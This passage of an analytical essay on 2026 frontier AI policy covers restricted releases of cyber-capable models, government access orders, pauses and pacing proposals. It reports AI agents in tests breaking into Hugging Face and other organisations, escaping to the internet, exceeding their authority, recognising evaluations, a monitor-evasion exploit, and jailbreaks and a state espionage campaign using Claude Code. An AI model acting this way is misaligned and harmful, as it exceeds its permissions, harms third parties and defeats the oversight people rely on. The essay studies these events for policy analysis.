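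| GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview's April score | By 13 May | 36 days |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 days |
| Fable 5 returns after a suspension | 1 July | 85 days |
| Open-weight models catch up, at the lag AISI estimated in July | 7 August to 7 November | 4 to 7 months |
| Many other companies have similar models, by Anthropic's June forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

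Partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so each interval is slightly too short for them. The first interval is also the most pessimistic, because AISI measured what GPT-5.5 could do when directed to attack. OpenAI's safeguards may prevent an ordinary customer from getting that much help.

Open-weight models matter most for this calculation because nobody can supervise their use. In July the institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. With the old gap, defenders could have expected to stay ahead until between October 2026 and February 2027, and the narrower gap shortens that lead by two or three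 months.

These dates are projections, and Mythos Preview may take longer than usual to match because it was an unusually large advance. In February, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, 111 days after the restriction began. British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But it was the strongest open-weight model so far on these tasks, and its safeguards did not block offensive requests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide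 margin*.

The restriction probably gave defenders at least four months before attackers could run a comparable model without supervision, which is long enough for the usual 90 days of repair. It gave them only about five weeks against a customer who could get around OpenAI's safeguards, which is too short for those repairs.

The restricted release didn't slow the race between developers. Rivals kept building, and Anthropic used part of the interval to prepare its own product, Fable 5, doubling the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. The work may have been nearly complete by 2 June, but outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards met a fixed standard or the standard changed. Anthropic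 defended the release partly by arguing that the safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. Stelling and colleagues had already criticised this kind of comparison.

Outsiders also cannot tell how long Anthropic would have held Mythos Preview back without the test results. The model was expensive to run, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so a slow rollout might have suited the company anyway. But customers wanted the model, and Anthropic provided much of its early use for free, so the danger was probably the main reason for the restricted release.

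### The US government takes over the gate

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

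The letter didn't explain the concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and that all of them could produce the demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners only capabilities that they could get from other models.

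Nationality is also a strange criterion for dealing with a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. It makes more sense if the aim was to keep a strategic asset in American hands, and the way access returned fits that reading. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while foreign partners in Glasswing had to wait. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests.

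The evidence for this effect is stronger than the evidence for the motive. Officials cited the risk that hostile actors would bypass the safeguards, but the administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. That quarrel can't be the whole explanation. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Whatever the motive, American defenders had regained access to Mythos 5 while allied defenders had not.

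Anthropic had invited some of this government control. In April it presented Glasswing partly as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Releasing a model only to named organisations also makes it easy for a government to restrict access by country. In August Anthropic was still expanding access to Mythos in collaboration with the US government. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

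This could make a race between states worse, because a government that has seen American models suddenly withdrawn has a reason to build its own or to rely on open-weight models that nobody can switch off. Anthropic objected to the procedure, but it wants government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak, if applied as a general standard, would stop nearly all new releases.

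### GPT-6 Astra and access by tier

OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattacks, and it concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the unfinished model. It also paused some training that month. On 1 September, after more tests, it placed Astra at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. Astra was the first model placed at that level, so it was the first to trigger the requirement in OpenAI's framework for safeguards during development.

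OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber tools for a limited group. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra would otherwise have been ready, so it is unclear how much of the 27 days was delay.

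By then both companies were withholding an ability and selling the rest of the model. This costs a developer much less than withholding the whole model, so it is easier to sustain while rivals are releasing products. But it protects the public only while the safeguards work, whereas an attacker couldn't jailbreak Mythos Preview without first getting access to it.

Both companies have since widened their restricted tiers:

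- OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders gained a second tier in August, with a model less likely to refuse risky tasks, as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reported.
- Later that month Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside security products. Customers can receive a suggested patch from the model but can't give it instructions of their own, an arrangement that Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes as much less risky than direct access.
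- On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers to which security professionals can apply. Its restricted line has meanwhile moved on, and the product page is now titled *Claude Mythos 5.2*.
- On 5 November OpenAI introduced a specialised model in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, available first to a limited number of Daybreak customers.

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. According to reporting collected in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, GPT-6 Cyber covered 948 potential flaws in Linux in one project for $1.2 million, about $1,270 each, and prepared patches for them. Supplying patches along with the bug reports addresses the shortage that held Glasswing back in May. The same article reports a complaint from some security researchers that the limits on Daybreak's defender tier leave them worse equipped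 than attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This complaint will become stronger if open-weight models keep improving, because a vetting programme restrains only those who apply to it.

### A state with ordinary accounts

A rival state can use a model without stealing it if it can open an account. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for espionage against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. In findings published that November, Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each operation.

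Monitoring detected the campaign only after it had begun, and a small number of the intrusions had succeeded. Over ten days, Anthropic investigated the campaign's extent, closed accounts as it identified them, and warned the victims and the authorities. These details come from Anthropic itself, which can report only the campaigns it notices.

Vetting would have made GTG-1002's operation harder. The group had persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security work, and a programme that checks applicants' identities doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement of a cover story. But the group used a tool that was on general sale, so a restriction covering only the strongest model, like the one on Mythos Preview, would not have affected it. If Anthropic had vetted every user of its programming tools, the group could have turned to another company's model or to an open-weight one, perhaps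 with worse results.

Restricting access hinders a state most when the restricted model is far better than anything else available, which is also when the state has most to gain from stealing it. Every organisation with access is a possible route to the model, and Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. Monitoring is still useful after a state obtains a legitimate account, but neither monitoring nor restricted access helps once the state runs the model on its own machines.

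### Can tests support these decisions?

The decisions to restrict rested on firmer evidence than the decisions to release. Finding thousands of real flaws proves that a model can find them. Releasing Fable 5 required Anthropic to show that users could not extract the same ability, which no amount of testing can establish. Government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The Amazon report still reached the government within three days of the launch. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in that report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests, and the company expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

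The government and Anthropic disagreed mostly about what the Amazon report meant. There was no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so the government could treat the findings as a national emergency while Anthropic considered them routine. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Under the first criterion, the same jailbreak would become less serious whenever a rival released a capable model without safeguards.

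Capability tests are also becoming too easy for the strongest models. Once the newer Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulations, a more capable model could only complete them more often. AISI expected this and is building simulations with active defences, since undefended ones will no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Until harder tests exist, a developer may know that a model exceeds what the tests can measure, but not by how much. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" was a sensible response to that kind of uncertainty, because it triggered precautions before the measurements were conclusive. But it also gives a developer under commercial pressure more discretion, since the developer must judge how much doubt is acceptable.

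Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during an evaluation that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves better under observation makes its safeguards look stronger than they are, and one that holds back makes its abilities look weaker. A high score on a dangerous task is still evidence of ability, so the case for restricting Mythos Preview still holds, but both possibilities weaken the case for releasing a model because its test results were reassuring. Training on a test scenario can create a similar problem. According to the Vanguard article, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of an earlier incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test. Good behaviour in that scenario is now weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a different one.

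Anthropic could not have learned from any test of Mythos Preview how long to hold it back, because that depended on how soon others would catch up. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models provides part of the answer, which weakens the objection that evaluations reveal nothing about the strategic situation. But developers of open-weight models can also learn from it how close they are to the closed models, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that knowledge can increase the danger.

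## The training pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

A developer that withholds a finished model can still start building the next one. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their development of new models several times, while Google and others carried on. It matters why the two companies accepted the risk of falling behind, and for how long.

### The Hugging Face breach and the August pause

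Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test. METR judged that they were mostly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

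OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored this work in stages under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which the company suspended internal access to a different model trained for long tasks. That model had failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations missed. OpenAI first learned of these failures by using the model, then built new evaluations from them.

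OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

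OpenAI said it paused because of the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its framework committed it to pause development at that level while it worked out safeguards. But OpenAI made the formal finding only on 1 September, four days after it restarted the large run. In August it was therefore applying the threshold early, on a suspicion, and the breach added urgency. Fortune quoted the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

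Some of the slowdown continued after the pause. OpenAI now monitors tool use by its strongest models throughout training and testing, which it estimates takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses. On a fixed supply of chips, the company can therefore do about a sixth less of that work. It also began rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's rewrite in February gives reason to be suspicious when a company rewrites its framework just after a threshold has started to matter, though the August changes added safeguards.

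On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 31 August, however, it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It was probably responding to incidents it had discovered in July, in which its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

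### The September pause has ended

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

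OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, after 11 days, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed training. It found no route that agents could easily use without being detected by its monitors.

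OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, rivals had no public confirmation that OpenAI was training again. This delay matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company is less likely to hold back if it learns late that its rival has stopped holding back.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. Shelving a product is a larger commercial sacrifice than an 11-day pause, but OpenAI continued to work on the series. By the end of November it had rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario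 TI.

| Step | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspends internal access to a long-running model, by 20 July | Failures in use that evaluations had missed | Not public |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Possible Critical threshold, and the Hugging Face breach | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and some training environments, announced 31 August | Probably its own incidents in tests | Several weeks for the environments |
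| OpenAI pauses training and tool use, 20 September | An agent's escape to the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Internal tests; no published threshold reported | Planned October release dropped |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, announced 30 November | By its account, no incident | At least six weeks |

Only the August pause has a clear link to a framework's threshold. Incidents explain most of the others, and help explain why companies stopped while rivals continued. A developer whose agents break into other companies may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, which makes racing less profitable for that developer whatever its rivals do. In the payoff tables, this has the same effect as a fine. The incentive to pause weakens once the developer has fixed the fault, which may be why most of these pauses lasted only days or weeks.

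### Amodei's September plan

Anthropic had already argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, Semafor reported. On 12 September its chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of AI (recursive self-improvement) and that the Hugging Face breach showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but the essay doesn't derive that timeline.

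Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now researchers can study deception and unauthorised attacks in real systems. He believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

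1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. The precedent is banking supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Of the three steps, this one would provide the most information that rivals need for a pacing agreement, because it covers models still in training.

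Outside assessors have already found flaws that companies missed. METR and Redwood, another research organisation, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI and discovered an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

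Competition makes outside checks on AI companies necessary, but it also gives each company a reason to restrict them. Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz praises the commitment but finds that neither company gives evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. METR reported that Anthropic's capability progress had nearly doubled in speed over the past year, mainly because the company used its own AI. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI.

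### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". The obstacle is antitrust law. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that restrict output. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to train stronger models before June, customers would wait longer for better products and neither company would have to fear being overtaken by the other. A court could treat such an agreement as an ordinary cartel.

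Sincere concern about safety might not be a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could try to argue that their case is different, perhaps by presenting an agreement as a technical safety standard, but a testing standard is much easier to defend than a shared limit on the speed of development.

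A company may still slow down on its own, announce it and hope that others follow. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all. Neither is a good substitute for a contract, because a competitor can abandon a public pledge whenever it likes, and a law may take longer to pass than the next generation of models takes to develop. Amodei therefore needs government for his second step even if every chief executive agrees with him.

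The government's response so far has been a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord may make outside scrutiny more common, which Amodei welcomes, but none of its main provisions sets a pace for AI development.

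### A legal speed limit

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. He asked Congress to require embedded evaluators, independent testers with the power to block dangerous models, and risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. His other two proposals directly concern the pace of AI development.

One of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period of initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. Safety research would be exempt. Amodei wants to keep companies from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human involvement. He doesn't want to forbid all use of AI in building AI, which includes routine work such as filtering data.

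The more a new model would speed up a company's research, the more time the company loses by waiting to use it. Suppose the new model lets researchers work *k* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *w* days, they do work with the old model that would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new one, so they lose *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days. A 90-day wait sets them back 30 days if *k* is 1.5 and 81 days if *k* is 10.

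The rule would therefore slow development only modestly while AI is a useful assistant, but much more once AI does most of the work. This is consistent with Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a reactor, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. A 90-day wait would also limit a chain of models that each help build the next to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait would limit it to about six. But the limit applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The agency would therefore have to compare each model with one from several months earlier as well as with the previous one.

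Amodei's other proposal would let regulators block a model that crosses a capability threshold unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on training compute, and a qualified agency would set the thresholds, according to Diario TI. He proposes no values for the thresholds. A capability threshold avoids the drift that affects a fixed FLOP threshold because it depends on what a model can do, however the developer trained it. But nobody can measure a model's capability before training begins, so a regulator that wants to stop a run in advance must rely on forecasts or tests of unfinished versions.

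A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of limits. The first limit should depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor its model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company argues that common standards would let a developer be careful without falling behind competitors, and cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause.

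OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. A model's perplexity is 4 if it typically gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter, and 2 if that probability is one half. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values also come from internal code that outsiders can't check.

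A threshold based only on a base model's perplexity would have a serious flaw, because it would have missed all 18 months of gains at OpenAI that SemiAnalysis attributes to post-training. But OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, and Amodei called the metric a step towards a common measure. OpenAI leaves open who would enforce its limits and what part governments would play. If the companies agreed among themselves to enforce the limits, they would run into antitrust law again.

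### Anthropic's delay and its rivals' response

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving later ones. With *k* at 1.5, this delays that research by less than five days.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work after dozens moved earlier. Amodei describes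 these measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

Weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under its current policy, that finding requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals can show they are careful, but Amodei presents the delay as voluntary. The delay is therefore evidence that a leading developer may slow down when its policy allows it to continue, which few critics of the February rewrite expected.

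Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. The real loss may be smaller, because Anthropic can use the same chips and researchers to improve existing models in the meantime. Outsiders can't confirm that the company would otherwise have been ready in November.

No rival is known to have matched the delay. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security. In his view, a company can slow down when its own product requires it. This approach works for faults that a company can see and that would hurt the company itself, but it gives the company no reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on others.

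Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a weak source that republishes other outlets' articles. The releases show that Google kept releasing models after September's calls for restraint, but they can't have been a response to Anthropic's delay, which became public later. Constantin reported that on the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress. A company that benefits from AI-assisted research has more to lose from a waiting period.

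### Too little restraint

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver should stop rather than just slow down, because the driver doesn't know where the edge is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control. A 14-day wait for each generation would then delay that loss by 84 days.

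By the same method, Amodei's legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two he hoped for in September. But Häggström generously assumes that progress stops during each wait. If researchers keep working with the old model and *k* is again 1.5, Anthropic's wait would add only 28 days and the legal wait four to six months, well short of a year. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly argues in Common Dreams (2026) that nothing in the plan would keep progress from accelerating dramatically.

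Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors must do so too. He belongs to a camp that wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident about safety or how he would discover that he was wrong. He wants Amodei to answer the simpler question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined.

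Mowshowitz supports all the proposals he discusses but worries about their enforcement. Developers already test their models, and a company can write a risk report that satisfies the letter of a law while avoiding its purpose. Anthropic keeps one framework for California's law and another for its own policy. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a deeper objection in Common Dreams. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval may simply authorize dangerous work. Amodei's waiting period is less vulnerable to this objection than his thresholds, because it applies automatically once a model is much more capable, without regulators first having to establish that it is dangerous.

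### Whose interests pacing serves

David Sacks, a former White House AI official, calls the September plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the established laboratories would be able to keep others out if only firms with large legal departments could handle the rules. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who would control it.

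Amodei had answered a version of this charge in August, telling Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt firms below a certain revenue or training cost. The waiting period fits this defence, since it would restrict whoever has a much stronger new model and give others time to catch up. Audits and approval thresholds fit it less well, because a smaller company that reached the frontier would first face them just as it became a serious competitor.

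Anthropic's lobbying supports the charge better than its essays do. In October its lobbyists promoted a draft federal bill from industry that would have overridden some state AI laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI wrote, in a post on X reproduced by Common Dreams, that Anthropic had supported no other federal bill. He agrees with much of the November essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei now wants a federal law that sets a minimum states can exceed and does not weaken companies' liability for harm, and he promises to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publicly supporting a bill that contains his proposals.

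The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) sees commercial and geopolitical motives. It notes that the September essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that the company was committing to vast amounts of computing power. Zhang Xiaorong, an analyst it interviewed, suggests that Anthropic could explain slower revenue growth to investors as responsible leadership. The timing is weak evidence, because Amodei had been asking for government power to block unsafe models since June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The spending is better evidence, because a company that buys computing power years ahead is preparing to grow, though it may need much of that power to serve customers.

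Global Times also charges that pacing would contain China. Amodei's essay gives the newspaper material for this charge, because it also supports export controls on advanced chips, proposes stronger measures against distillation and warns that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". He replies in effect that the limits would bind American companies first and that he wants an agreement with China. But the Chinese government may see an agreement on pace, combined with chip controls, as a deal that keeps China behind. Asked about Amodei's argument, the Chinese foreign ministry said that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI.

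### Bills before Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The pause would prevent one American company from gaining by continuing while another stopped, and it would remove the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying a law. It would not bind developers in rival countries, which is Amodei's main objection to pauses.

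The permanent ban would also need a definition that regulators could apply. Models already exceed people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others, so someone would have to decide which abilities count and measure them before a developer exceeded the limit. Westover and Sheffield's doubts about predicting danger apply here as well as to Amodei's thresholds. The temporary pause is easier to administer because it stops advanced work before anyone has to determine where that limit is, but stopping earlier also gives up more of the benefits.

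Rep. Lieu's office has publicised another measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, in connection with OpenAI's August warning about Astra. Amodei's principles are still an outline, with no accompanying bill. None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

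## Whether American restraint would hand China the lead

A pause at an American company or an act of Congress would not bind developers in China, so critics of both ask who would be ahead when the restraint ended. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", a remark quoted in a podcast on Chinese AI by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks argued that the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation.

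Some supporters of a slowdown accept part of this argument. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) warns that if Chinese laboratories catch up or come close, American companies will feel pressure to skip precautions and governments will hesitate to regulate. It calls for the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Both sides therefore need to know how long the lead is and how much of it each kind of restraint would use up.

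### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The average covers both closed and open-weight Chinese models. Epoch put GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models trailed by three to six months, and suggests that the gap could now grow to nine.

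The choice of tests explains much of this spread. When Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, it scored about as well on dozens of benchmarks as a Western model from February, which implies a gap of four months. But Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment had put the gap at four to six months on public tests, whose questions developers can see, and eight to ten on private ones. Chinese laboratories may be training for the published questions, perhaps without meaning to. The British institute's figure of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks.

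The measured gap also depends on when companies release their models. Epoch counts from a model's release date, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. Measured progress also comes in jumps. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. Judged by those two models, the measured gap grew by four months in four months, even if Chinese researchers were making steady progress on models they hadn't yet released.

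All of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this lag from the time China will need to reach the current American level, which is harder to estimate but matters more to anyone considering a pause. If Chinese developers could progress only half as fast without American models to learn from, a six-month lag would take them twelve months to close.

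### What the difference in computing power predicts

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how far ahead the United States would be if Chinese companies couldn't copy. According to ChinaTalk's account of the calculation, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving about 6.5, which is close to the gap that Epoch measures.

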